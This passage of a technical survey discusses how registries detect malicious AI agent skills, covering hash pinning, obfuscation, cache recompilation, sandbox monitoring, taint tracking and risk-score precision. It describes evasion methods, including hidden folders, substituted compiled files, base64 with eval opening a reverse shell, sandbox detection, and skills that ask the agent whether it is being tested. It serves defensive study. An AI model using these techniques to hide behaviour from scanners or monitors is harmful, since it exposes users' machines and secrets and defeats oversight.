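*Restricting the language* moves the work to the code's author. Metere's theory does this indirectly, because the highest verification level requires removing `eval` and similar constructs. *Eval begone!* suggests that `eval` would often be easy to remove. Plug-in systems are harder to rewrite, and some skills exist to run code that the user supplies. Metere accepts that those skills should not aim for the highest level. A registry could accept them under a different policy.

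A *run-time check* runs once the missing value exists. When notes-backup is about to connect, a control on outgoing traffic can compare the real host with a list of approved ones. The result is exact for that connection but comes too late for someone deciding whether to install the skill. The check works only if every connection goes through the control, including those that other programs open for the script.

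Wu and colleagues suggest running only the parts of a skill with dynamic calls in a sandbox, which would take less effort than testing the whole skill. A test run differs from a permanent control because it shows only what happened during the test. The next section, "Code that is deliberately obscured", discusses test runs.

The best response depends on what the analyser could not determine. An unresolved host suits a run-time check because the operation type and the data are already known. When a script chooses between a few modules, the analyser should list the candidates and flag the script for review only if one of them does something the user has not approved. Outside text passed to `eval` should get the "anything" record, because reviewers have no code to judge yet.

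### When the content changes after review

A downloaded script or instruction page may change between the review and the agent's use of it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on a demonstration in which a skill passed several scanners because the outside page it relied on changed only after the scans. Such changes can also happen without bad intent, for example when a company updates its installer.

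A checker can detect such a change with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file's content. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file that matches a hash from a good modern method. *Pinning* means accepting only content with the expected hash:

1. During the review, the checker downloads the file, analyses it and stores its hash with the operation records.
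2. Before the file runs, the user's machine downloads it once and computes the hash again.
3. If the hashes match, the machine runs that same copy. Otherwise it stops and requests a new review.

The machine must not download the file again after step 2, because the second copy might be different. Once a downloaded script is pinned, the checker can analyse it as if it were part of the skill and add its operations to the list.

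A pin covers only the content that was hashed. If the pinned script downloads a library, the library needs its own pin. A version number gives less protection than a hash, because some publishers can attach the same number to different content. Pinning also delays security fixes, since every update needs a new hash and should go through a new review.

Some content has to change. In notes-backup, `git pull` is there to fetch new notes, so a pin would defeat its purpose. The agent's other controls have to limit what the new text can cause. An instruction page on the web usually doesn't need to be fetched, because its author can copy it into the skill, where the checker can read it and include it in the hash.

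*Re-scanning* helps where pinning is impractical. A registry can download each linked page regularly, compare its hash with the last one and repeat the full analysis only if they differ. With a daily check, a harmful change can go unnoticed for up to a day. Re-scanning also works only if the registry receives the same page as the user, and even an honest site may serve different versions by country or device.

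Every time Metere's runtime loads a skill, it checks the signature on the skill's content and recomputes the effects of its scripts. It refuses the highest verification level if those effects differ from the stored result. This catches changes to the skill's own files. If only an outside page has changed, the files, the signature and the computed effects all stay the same. A registry would have to store that page's hash along with the skill's own hashes to detect that its records were out of date.

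## Code that is deliberately obscured

A matching hash shows that the user's machine will run the same file that the checker examined. That is little help if the checker misunderstood the file, and some programmers write code to be misunderstood. *Obfuscation* means making a program harder to understand without changing what it does. A company may do this to stop competitors copying its code, and a thief may do it to get past a scanner.

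### What obscuring changes

Obscuring a script can remove the words that a scanner's rules search for, but the script still opens the same file and contacts the same host. The renamed import shown earlier has this effect by accident.

An author can also move code where the scanner does not read it. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, surveyed nine skill scanners and found that every one had a blind spot, such as a folder or file type it skips. Skipping files saves time and reduces false alarms, but an agent running the skill can open them.

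The file a reviewer inspects may also differ from the one that runs. Python can load a compiled copy of a module instead of the readable source beside it, and the two may contain different programs.

Ji and colleagues tested 1,613 malicious skills on eight scanners. Rewriting the text got more than 80 per cent of the skills past most rule-based scanners, and moving the harmful part out of view got at least 90 per cent past every scanner. Liao and colleagues tested 100 skills with substituted compiled files on seven scanners. Between 94 and 100 of the skills got past each scanner, and no scanner identified the hidden behaviour. Both studies tested deliberate attempts to deceive scanners, so they do not show how often skill authors make such attempts.

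### Two results from theory

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) showed that obfuscation can defeat tools that analyse both a program's text and what it does. It used *opaque constants*, values that stay the same in every run but come from a calculation that an analyser cannot easily solve. When a program uses these values as memory addresses or to choose its next instruction, the analyser can no longer track the data or determine which code runs. The calculation can be based on a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method, so improving the analyser would not remove the difficulty. The paper concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware.

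If an opaque constant hides only a host name, the extractor can still record a network send with an unresolved target. Running the program easily reveals the constant if the run reaches the line that computes it.

Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscation tool can rewrite every program so that the program's code reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by running it on inputs of their choice.

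The idea behind the proof uses two small programs with the same secret numbers *a* and *b*:

- *C* returns *b* if its input is *a*, and otherwise returns 0.
- *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and answers "yes" if the result is *b*.

Anyone who has the code of both programs can give *C* to *D* and get the answer "yes". This still works after obfuscation, because both programs must behave as before. Someone who can only try inputs has almost no chance of guessing *a* and has no code for *C* to give to *D*, so they cannot distinguish *C* from a program that always returns 0. Someone with the code can therefore learn something that they could not learn by trying inputs, however well the tool obscures it.

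The theorem shows that some specially built programs must reveal something, which need not be anything a security reviewer wants to know. It does not imply that a scanner can understand every obscured script, because it may be possible to hide other programs very well. Cryptographers have since constructed weaker forms of obfuscation that work for programs in general.

Even the perfect obfuscation that Barak and colleagues ruled out would leave a program's behaviour visible. A perfectly obscured notes-backup would still have to request the settings file from the operating system and connect to `api.notes.example`. This is the main argument for observing untrusted code while it runs. But observation can miss behaviour that depends on a specific input. For example, an observer who never gives *C* the right input sees only zeros.

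### Is obscurity itself evidence?

BIV's classifier labelled 90 per cent of obfuscation mismatches adversarial, but that figure is of little help here because the classifier's own rules partly determine it. Comparing malicious and honest code would give a better estimate.

Legitimate code is often hard to read for ordinary reasons. *Minification* removes spaces and shortens names to make files smaller, and *bundling* combines a program and its libraries into one file. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious packages, describes bundling as common in JavaScript development and notes that some legitimate packages use obfuscation to protect intellectual property.

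*Nowhere to Hide* (2022) reports that Skolka and colleagues studied scripts on the 100,000 most popular websites. Their classifiers labelled 38 per cent of the scripts as minified and fewer than 1 per cent as obfuscated. In contrast, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found some form of obfuscation in 49 per cent of a set of malicious software packages.

Neither figure is about agent skills, but together they show how much a rule's accuracy depends on what counts as "obscured". Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. If 49 per cent of the malicious skills and 1 per cent of the benign ones are obfuscated, a rule that flags obfuscation raises 148 alarms, about a third of them correct. If the rule also flags minified code, and a further 38 per cent of the benign skills are minified, it flags 3,861 benign skills and at most 100 malicious ones, so at least 97 per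 cent of its alarms are false.

Obfuscation is therefore a reason to investigate further, while minification alone is almost no evidence of whether code is malicious. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) notes that many harmless packages contain obfuscated code and use the network and the shell, so these features do not identify malicious packages. Even encoding combined with `eval` is not conclusive, because Skolka and colleagues found that methods based on `eval` were the most common among obfuscated scripts on popular websites.

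Wu and colleagues describe a case in which obscurity led to the right verdict. A skill for editing presentations declared only that it would read, write and list files. One line of its 38-kilobyte JavaScript file decoded a base64 string and passed it to `eval`. Every 30 seconds, the hidden code tried to open a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the user's machine.

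The model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the skill as safe with a confidence of 0.82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified it as safe and described its encoding and code evaluation as "necessary for its core functionality". BIV's code analysis had recorded an undeclared code evaluation and an undeclared base64 decoding on the same line, a combination BIV rates as High risk, so its detector overrode the judge's label and marked the skill as malicious.

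The trace in BIV's evidence lists the evaluation and the encoding but no network connection, so a harmless script packed in the same way could have produced the same evidence. Decoding the string would have shown a reviewer that a presentation editor opens a shell to a fixed outside host, which is a much clearer reason to refuse the skill.

### Decoding, refusing and recompiling

An analyser can decode base64 or compressed text without running the code around it:

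1. Find each constant that the script decodes.
2. Decode it with the analyser's own decoder.
3. If the result is code, parse it and extract its operations.
4. Repeat the process on the result until no encoded constants remain or the analyser reaches a size limit.

Records made from decoded code should give the encoded line as their location and mention the decoding in their provenance. Decoding needs a size limit because a small compressed file can expand enormously, and an analyser that reaches the limit should write an `unresolved` record. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* reports that the malicious packages most often used base64 or hexadecimal encoding, both of which are easy to reverse. Liao and colleagues' validator also recovers commands from pictures and compiled Python files.

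Decoding has the advantage of requiring no judgement about the author. A harmless string produces harmless records or none. Decoding does not work on encrypted code unless the analyser can obtain the key.

Minified code is a smaller problem for an extractor that uses a syntax tree, because spacing and the names of local variables do not affect which functions the code calls. Bundles are harder to handle. *CASHEWS* points out that a language model may have to read a whole bundle even if only a small part is relevant. An extractor would list the operations of every library in the bundle, including those the skill never uses.

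A checker can refuse files it cannot read. Ji and colleagues consider this for skills that keep unreadable files in folders that scanners skip. It would make hiding code there harder, but it would also block legitimate skills that include images, fonts or other binary data. A narrower rule would refuse unreadable files only if something in the skill runs or decodes them.

*Recompilation* offers a more precise check when a readable version exists. Python translates a module's source into instructions for its interpreter and stores them in a cache file so that the module loads faster next time. The file's header helps Python decide whether the cache is current, but it does not prove that the cached instructions came from the source beside it. Liao and colleagues test this directly in their validator:

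1. It pairs the cache with its source file and identifies the Python version.
2. It compiles the inspected source with the same version.
3. It ignores file names and line tables, which can differ between honest copies.
4. It compares the remaining instructions and constants exactly, so even one changed web address causes a mismatch.

They tried several checks on 100 substituted caches and 100 legitimate ones:

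| Check | Substitutions found | Legitimate caches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every cache | 100 | 100 |
| Check the header | 0 | 14 |
| Look for suspicious instructions | 100 | 17 |
| Recompile and compare | 100 | 0 of the 86 with source; no answer on 14 |

The last check gave no verdict on 14 legitimate caches because they came without source code. No false alarms among 86 pairs is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. The comparison takes about two milliseconds per package, so running time is no reason to leave it out.

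Liao and colleagues' complete validator blocks caches without source instead of abstaining, so it rejects those 14 legitimate files. When they tested removing one check at a time, switching off the findings about compiled files lowered the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 6.0 per cent. The validator didn't miss any more attacks, because other checks had already caught the same skills. A registry that wants to accept more legitimate skills could send files without source to a reviewer.

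Another option is to rebuild the code from source, where source is available. Liao and colleagues replaced the supplied caches with freshly compiled ones, which removed the substituted instructions in all 99 packages they tried to repair. A registry could do this for every Python skill without deciding whether anyone intended harm. The same might work for minified JavaScript if the author supplied the original source and the exact build settings.

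Recompilation shows only that the compiled file matches the source. The checker still has to extract operations from the source, which may itself be obscured. Liao and colleagues tested only Python 3.11, and their comparison could not check 50 cases in which a skill used its own loading mechanism and supplied no source.

### Observing operations in a sandbox

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, contact a host or start another program. Each request, called a *system call*, looks much the same whether the source code is readable or obscured. A monitor can therefore run a skill in an isolated environment and translate its system calls into operation records.

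| What the monitor sees | Operation record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A file opened for reading | file read, with the actual path | which parts of the content the script uses |
| A file opened for writing, or a deletion | file write or file delete | whether the user wanted the change |
| A connection to an address | network send, with address and port | the host name and encrypted content, unless the monitor gets them elsewhere |
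| A program started | program run, with its file and arguments | the program's purpose |
| No system call | no environment read | whether the script read a variable |

The last row matters for notes-backup. A program receives its environment variables when it starts, so reading `NOTES_TOKEN` on line 4 makes no system call. Static analysis finds this read easily. For the other lines, running the code shows what the static records left unresolved, including which git program the machine uses, where symbolic links lead and which hosts git contacts. These details apply only to that run and machine.

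Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, monitor a coding agent and every process it starts inside a small virtual machine. Their security analysis has four classes of rules, which correspond closely to operation types:

| Rule class | Type and deciding field | Likely result for notes-backup |
|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials and secrets | file read; sensitivity | no alert, unless the settings file is on the list of secrets |
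| Changing or deleting files outside the workspace | file write or delete; target | no alert if the notes are in the workspace |
| Running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges | program run; target | no alert for a normal copy of git |
| Contacting untrusted domains | network send; target | an alert until somebody approves `api.notes.example` |

Each rule examines a single system call. In one of Bühler and colleagues' examples, the agent's log shows only that the agent ran a helper script, while the system calls show that the script opened a private key and contacted an outside host. Two rules raise alerts, but neither requires proof that the key was the data sent.

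The researchers tested one attack from each of five categories. For each attack, they ran the agent five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alert in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry out the attack.

All four misses came from one attack, a backdoor that added an outside address to the local Git settings. The agent never sent anything to that address during the test, and the change stayed inside the workspace, where the rules allow writes. Static analysis of the attack's script could have recorded the change to the Git settings, so the operation list is still needed alongside a sandbox, even when the harmful code runs. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 32 runs covered only five tasks.

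### Following a secret through a run

Ji and colleagues' SkillDetonate also checks whether sensitive data reaches an untrusted host. When the skill opens a sensitive file, a layer between the skill and the disk returns a numbered marker instead of the secret. SkillDetonate then follows the marker through files, processes and the text the agent reads. If a process reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file that process writes afterwards.

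This method works without decoding or decrypting anything, because it follows the connections between processes and files instead of comparing their contents. Its drawback is over-tainting. If a program reads a key and then writes an unrelated log, the log is marked too.

A skill can write new instructions while it runs, and these might never reach the agent during the test, a problem that general malware sandboxes don't have. SkillDetonate therefore gives any new instruction file to the agent in the same session. Two policies then decide the verdict. One forbids marked data from reaching unapproved hosts, and the other forbids writing outside approved folders and using programs from untrusted sources.

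On the synthetic benchmark SkillJect, SkillDetonate caught 97 per cent of 450 malicious skills, a third of them in their original form and the rest obscured in two ways. It flagged three of 150 harmless skills. Removing parts of the system shows what they contribute:

| Version | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without following marked data | 95.8% | 16.0% |
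| Without passing new instructions to the agent | 74.7% | 0.7% |

Following the data hardly changed how many attacks SkillDetonate caught, but it prevented most of the false alarms. This supports the earlier argument for recording data flows as well as separate reads and sends. Most of the drop in detection in the last row comes from skills that produce their real instructions only at run time, for which detection fell from 95.3 to 30.0 per cent.

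On 622 real malicious skills, SkillDetonate caught 87 per cent on average across the original and obscured forms. Ji and colleagues had excluded 81 of their initial 703 skills because they could not reproduce the attacks in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, it would have caught about 78 per cent of the 703 in their original form. A registry that has to check every submission should expect some skills that will not run in its sandbox. Each run takes about two and a half minutes, which Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* considers acceptable for a check done once, at installation.

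### Combining a sandbox with static evidence

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious sandbox. Claude Opus 4.8 follows a skill's safe instructions but skips any step that would steal credentials, send out private data or cause other serious harm. It records each command it skips and why. A skipped step can count as evidence of intent if the system can trace it to a file in the skill.

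Their scoring gives full weight to an action that the monitor observed, somewhat less to a dangerous command found in the skill but blocked, and less than half to a security-related remark with no basis in the skill's files. An operation record can make the same distinction in its provenance field. Without it, an agent's statement that it refused to upload a password might look like evidence of an upload.

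The researchers gave the same language-model system different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
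| All of these | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence produced the largest gain. Adding static findings to it caught five more malicious skills without more false alarms. But static findings without a sandbox made the system miss many more attacks. The static findings were matches from general malware rules, so the experiment does not measure the value of operation records with targets and data flows.

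Some of the gain may also come from the model in the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8, which reads the skill and comments on what it finds, while Qwen models do the later analysis. A second opinion from Claude Opus 4.8 without a sandbox would have been a useful comparison. Some of the harmless labels are uncertain, because the researchers did not independently check the skills from one of their sources.

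### Untriggered branches and code that detects the sandbox

A sandbox records only what happens during the run, and the notes-backup script can easily stop before its upload. If the sandbox has no `NOTES_TOKEN`, the script stops with an error on line 4. If the variable exists but the settings file does not, the script stops on line 5. SkillDetonate returns "file not found" for files that are neither part of the skill nor on its list of sensitive files, so it could miss the upload.

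Ji and colleagues found the same problem in their real malicious skills, where some attacks needed a working server, an access key or an account that the sandbox lacked. But most misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction and did not carry it out, so SkillDetonate had nothing to observe. A user's agent might carry it out.

Repeated runs help when the agent's choices vary by chance. In Bühler and colleagues' test, the agent did not carry out the attack in 7 of 25 runs. If every run had this 28 per cent chance of missing an attack, three independent runs would all miss it about 2 per cent of the time. The real chance varies between skills, and repetition does not help when an attack runs only if it finds a file or date that the sandbox never provides.

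*SkillSentry* (2026) builds decoy environments that adapt to the skill, to supply the missing conditions. It also runs the same task without the skill and compares the two runs, which helps separate the skill's effects from suspicious actions the agent might have taken anyway. It reached an average F1 of 0.93 on harmful skills modified to evade detection.

Another approach is *forced execution*, which makes a program enter branches whose conditions are not met. *FV8* (2024) presents a JavaScript engine that does this and handles eight of ten categories of obfuscation from earlier research on npm packages. Forced execution can expose code that an ordinary run would never reach, but it can also combine conditions that could never occur together, so its records should be marked "possible" until another run confirms them. For written instructions, Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to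 follow every branch of a skill, including those that an ordinary agent would decline.

Some malicious code looks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. A skill can also ask the agent to judge whether it is being tested, or try to persuade the agent to stop. More realistic test machines and varied prompts make such evasion harder, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* describes an older attack that stayed hidden without checking for a sandbox. The harmful code in the package flatmap-stream was encrypted with the description of the package it targeted. It became readable only inside that package, so decoding it without the key or running it elsewhere would not have revealed it.

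Choosing which skills to run creates another gap. Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that static analysis had flagged, which Pandey and colleagues put at 4.4 per cent of the collection. A skill that had successfully obscured its code would probably not have been flagged, and so would not have been run. Pandey and colleagues ran every skill in their sample, whatever its static risk. A registry that cannot run every skill could run a random sample as well as the suspicious ones, which would also help it estimate how much its static analysis misses.

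The static list can make those runs more useful. Its condition field can show which file, setting or date the sandbox needs to provide, and its `unresolved` records show which lines to observe most closely. After the run, the checker can look for logged operations that are missing from the list. If the list looked complete but the script contacts a host that isn't in it, either the extractor missed something or the script's author hid it. A human then needs to review the line responsible, whatever the rest of the script looks like.

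## Turning operation records into a decision

A registry can't have a person read every skill, so it needs a rule for using operation records to decide whether to allow a skill, block it or ask somebody. This table shows four common kinds of rule, which many checkers combine. Notes-backup is legitimate, so a good rule should allow it after at most a question or two.

| Rule | Result for notes-backup | What would let it through |
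|---|---|---|
| Compare declared and actual operations | two undeclared operations | a fuller description |
| Match targets against an allowlist | unknown host on line 6 | permission to send data to `api.notes.example` |
| Forbid certain flows | a secret reaches the network | an exception for the service that issued the token |
| Add up a risk score | depends on the severity of each finding | a higher threshold, or a script that does less |

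### Applying the first three rules

As shown earlier, comparing *declared and actual operations* finds two that the skill's description omits, the environment read and the program run. The author can fix this by adding that the skill logs in with a token and runs git. A malicious author could add the same sentence, so the comparison tests whether the description is complete, not whether the skill is safe. Authors can also pass by declaring every permission they can think of, so the comparison should also report declared operations that the code never performs, as BIV does.

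BIV's detector uses the comparison in the fixed risk rule that can override the language model's verdict. According to Wu and colleagues, a single undeclared "high-signal" capability can trigger that rule. If reading `NOTES_TOKEN` counted as one, the detector would mark notes-backup as malicious even if the model considered it safe.

An *allowlist* is a list of approved targets. It protects users only if the package cannot add to it, because otherwise a thief could add their own host. Execution-aware validation keeps its lists in the scanner's policy. A skill's description can explain why the skill needs a host, but Liao and colleagues do not let it add one to the lists. Permission to download from a host does not include permission to run the downloaded code.

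A general list is unlikely to include `api.notes.example`, so the checker would have to ask the user about line 6. The user could then allow `NOTES_TOKEN` and the settings file to be sent only to that host. Naming the data as well as the host would prevent a later version of the skill from sending the user's cloud keys to the same address. It would also have avoided the false alarm about clawcall, the phone skill described earlier.

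A rule that forbids flows from secrets to the network would block notes-backup and almost every other skill that logs in to a service. The rule becomes usable if it allows a token to go to its own service in a login header. Checking this requires the destination, which BIV's flow records don't include.

How useful flow rules are depends on the attacks. Bhardwaj found that SkillFortify's flow rule, which looks for encoding combined with an untrusted network destination, raised 44 findings on 270 malicious test skills, all in skills that simpler patterns had already flagged. Bhardwaj notes that none of the test skills contained an attack that only the flow would reveal. In the test by Liao and colleagues, the detector missed 70 more attacks when taint analysis was removed.

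### How an honest skill gets a high score

A *risk score* adds up pieces of evidence that would not justify a decision on their own. NVIDIA's SkillSpector gives each finding points based on its severity and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable content. The threshold for recommending against installation is 50.

Suppose the findings for notes-backup come to 40 points. They might be the call to git and the network requests that send the token and the settings file, all of which the skill needs to do its job. Because the skill contains a script, its score is 40 × 1.3 = 52 instead of the 40 it would get if it contained only prose, and SkillSpector recommends against installing it. The skill's author could lower the score only by removing functions or disguising them.

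The multiplier also penalises skills for containing code, although a checker can usually verify code more reliably than prose. A user who sees only "52" cannot tell whether it stands for one serious finding or several routine ones, so the report should show the records behind the number.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, use a more elaborate score, from 0 to 100. Each of five analyses can contribute up to a fixed maximum:

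- dangerous words and code patterns: 15 points
- unusual byte statistics, which suggest encoded content: 20
- data flows from a sensitive source to a sink: 30
- unusual combinations of imported libraries: 15
- mismatches between declared and actual capabilities: 10

The score gains 5 points if two independent analyses find something and 10 if three or more do. A skill goes to review at 25 points and is blocked at 45. Only the data-flow analysis can reach 25 on its own, so an attack without such a flow has to trigger at least two analyses to be reviewed.

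Chen and colleagues scored the main instruction files of 138,133 real skills. About 400 (0.3 per cent) reached 45. The researchers inspected the highest-scoring skills and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as virus scanners and programs for testing a network's defences. Automatically blocking skills that score 45 or more would probably remove many legitimate tools, so a reviewer should check those skills first.

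### What BIV found across a registry

Wu and colleagues compared declared and actual operations for 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and reported at least one mismatch in 80.0 per cent. This figure counts skills by name and includes only mismatches that a clustering program could group with similar ones. Counting each skill separately and including the ungrouped mismatches raises it to 91.0 per cent. Blocking every skill with a mismatch would therefore exclude most of the registry.

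Their classifier labelled 163,754 of the mismatches. It attributed 81.1 per cent to developers' oversight, a group that includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, and 18.9 per cent to adversarial intent. Fixed rules supplied 45.9 per cent of the labels, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the rest. The same model had helped to extract the capabilities, so the 80.0 and 81.1 per cent figures both depend partly on how it read the skills. Nobody checked the intent labels by hand.

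The 81.1 per cent also combines two kinds of mismatch. Of the 164,082 grouped mismatches, 99,202 were operations that the skill performed without declaring them. The other 64,880 were declared operations that BIV did not find. Unless an earlier rule applies, BIV's fixed rules label these as excess permissions or documentation errors, both of which count as oversight. Some may be BIV's own mistakes, because an accurate declaration looks unused if the analyser misses the operation.

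According to Wu and colleagues, the adversarial labels fall mainly on undeclared operations. If every adversarial label fell on an undeclared operation, about 31 per cent of undeclared operations would be labelled adversarial, compared with 18.9 per cent of all mismatches. A registry that reviews only undeclared operations should therefore expect apparent attacks to make up more than 18.9 per cent of what it reviews.

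Wu and colleagues turn these labels into a plan for the registry:

| Response | Skills | Share of registry |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security review, for apparent multi-step attacks | 2,490 | 5.0% |
| Review in context, for other suspicious cases | 8,389 | 16.8% |
| Corrections to the documentation | 28,940 | 57.9% |

Asking most authors for better documentation takes little effort and does little harm if the label is wrong. The review groups need more caution because a legitimate login can look much like the most common multi-step pattern, stealing a secret and then sending it out (1,587 skills).

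The classifier labelled 4,397 skills (8.8 per cent) malicious. In their scan of the same registry, described earlier, Zhao and colleagues confirmed just under 1 per cent as malicious. Their count leaves out attacks their scanner missed, but a ninefold difference still suggests that many of BIV's labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues describe the flagged skills as candidates for review.

### How the test set changes the result

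BIV's detector had an overall F1 of 0.949 on 906 skills. The researchers compared it with a single reading by the same language model and with the rule-based part of Cisco's scanner. The table gives each method's F1 on the three pools of skills that made up the test.

| Pool | Malicious | Harmless | BIV | Model alone | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real malicious skills | 44 | 410 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
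| Skill-Inject, synthetic | 160 | 42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| SkillJect, synthetic | 200 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 404 | 502 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

BIV did best on every pool, so its structured evidence seems to help. But 89 per cent of the malicious skills were synthetic, so they largely determine the overall score. They were also repetitive. The SkillJect pool, for example, combined 50 ordinary skills with four types of attack, so a detector that recognised only one type could catch up to 50 malicious skills.

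BIV caught 28 of the 44 real malicious skills. With so few cases, its true recall on similar skills could plausibly be from 49 to 76 per cent. BIV caught 38 of the 44 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, although overall F1 was almost the same, at 0.946.

SkillFortify's results vary even more. Bhardwaj reports that it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills with no false alarms, an F1 of 96.15 per cent, on 540 skills generated for its own benchmark. When Liao and colleagues later tested it on 500 attacks and 200 harmless skills, it caught 43 of the attacks, a recall of 8.6 per cent, and flagged half of the harmless skills.

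The recall is low partly because SkillFortify looks mainly for known patterns in text and code, while Liao and colleagues' attacks mostly hid the harmful part in pictures, compiled files or written instructions. The false alarms are harder to explain this way. Bhardwaj warns that the benchmark's harmless skills were generated to contain no malicious behaviour, and that real skills, which often start programs and use the network, would be a harder test. The choice of harmless skills mattered even within Liao and colleagues' study, where SkillFortify flagged only 3 of the 100 clean skills on which they had based their attacks.

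Other scanners' results also depend on the test. With a language model's help, Cisco's scanner caught 95.1 per cent of the malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' trial, but only 24.2 per cent in Liao and colleagues' test. The scanner's configuration may have differed between the tests, as well as the skills. A registry should therefore test a scanner on a sample of its own submissions before relying on a published score.

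### Where static analysis succeeds and fails

Results for each type of attack are more useful than a single score because they show which types a checker misses. Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric on 2,000 real skills assumed to be harmless and 266 malicious ones they had made. At the review threshold of 25, it caught 62.4 per cent of the malicious skills. The table gives some of the results by type.

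| Attack | Test skills | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out private data | 28 | 92.9% |
| Code hidden inside other data | 28 | 92.9% |
| Openly written dangerous command | 29 | 82.8% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 44.8% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Downloading and running a script | 29 | 27.6% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

SkillsMetric detects attacks well when they leave an unusual trace, such as a data flow to the network or a block of strange bytes. Prompt injection, meaning text that manipulates the agent, leaves no such trace when it consists only of ordinary sentences. The prompt injections that SkillsMetric did catch also contained code blocks.

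The attacks that destroyed files used standard functions for deleting files or changing permissions. They needed no network connection, encoding or unusual library. SkillsMetric gives deletion commands little weight because many legitimate scripts contain them. Because there were only 11 examples, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 25 per cent.

Operation records could reduce this gap. Chen and colleagues point out that deleting a user's `Projects` folder looks the same in code as an ordinary clean-up. The record for the first would be "file delete, `<home>/Projects`", while the record for the second might be "file delete, `<cwd>/tmp`". A rule that requires confirmation before any deletion outside the skill's own temporary files would catch the first without flagging the second, and applying it would not require knowing the author's intentions. The rule would still depend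 on the analyser resolving the path.

Chen and colleagues suggest using SkillsMetric as a fast first stage and sending only skills that score at least 25 to a language model. This would cut the cost of review to about a fiftieth, but the model would not review the 37.6 per cent of malicious skills that scored below 25, including all 11 that destroyed files. A registry could reduce this risk by also sending the model any skill with a high-impact record, such as a deletion in the home folder, whatever its score.

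### Why most alarms can be false

In BIV's test, 45 per cent of the skills were malicious. The share in real registries is far lower, so an alarm there is much more likely to be false. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the study that confirmed 157 malicious skills, reports a full collection of 98,380 skills. About one in 627, or 0.16 per cent, was therefore confirmed malicious.

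If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

BIV's overall recall was 0.928, and its false-positive rate was 11 of 502, or 2.2 per cent. Applied to this collection, these rates give:

- malicious skills caught: 0.928 × 157 ≈ 146
- harmless skills flagged: 11/502 × 98,223 ≈ 2,150
- precision: 146 / (146 + 2,150) ≈ 6 per cent

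About 94 per cent of alarms in the registry would be wrong, compared with 3 per cent in BIV's own test, even though the detector would be just as accurate.

Choosing the tool with the highest F1 can also be a mistake for such a registry. The single reading by a language model had a lower F1 than BIV but flagged only 3 of the 502 harmless skills. At the same prevalence, it would catch about 108 malicious skills and raise about 590 false alarms, so about 16 per cent of its alarms would be right. BIV would catch 38 more malicious skills but raise about 1,560 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alarms the registry can review. The false-alarm estimates are rough, because they are based on only 11 false alarms for BIV and 3 for the single reading.

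The 157 is a minimum because Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that static analysis had flagged and stopped each run after 60 seconds. They later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills they had not confirmed. They judged that 93.2 per cent of the 413 had harmful behaviour that the run had not triggered, and that another 1.9 per cent were attacks needing several sessions. The table shows how much the answer depends on whether those judgements are right.

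| Malicious skills in the collection | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157, the confirmed cases | 146 | 2,150 | 6% |
| 235, adding the multi-session attacks | 218 | 2,150 | 9% |
| 4,084, adding the untriggered cases too | 3,790 | 2,070 | 65% |

The last row is probably much too high. A condition in the code does not prove bad intent. Another 605 skills behaved suspiciously in the sandbox but were not confirmed as malicious, and Liu and colleagues describe most of them as benign tools. Yang and colleagues also reclassified 34 of the 157 as benign, so 157 is a minimum only under Liu and colleagues' definition of malicious.

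The estimate of 146 catches is also less certain than it looks, because one publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a single template. A detector would probably catch nearly all of those 85 or nearly none. If it missed all of them, it could catch at most 72 of the 157.

At the confirmed prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15 per cent for half of the alarms to be right. To show such a rate with reasonable confidence, a test would need about 2,000 harmless skills and no false alarms. BIV's test had only 502 harmless skills, and Bhardwaj's had 270. The rate seems achievable, since MalSkills' false alarms in its registry scan also came to about 0.15 per cent of the skills. MalSkills had a far higher rate on its own benchmark, so BIV's rate could be lower in a registry too.

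### When to allow, ask or block

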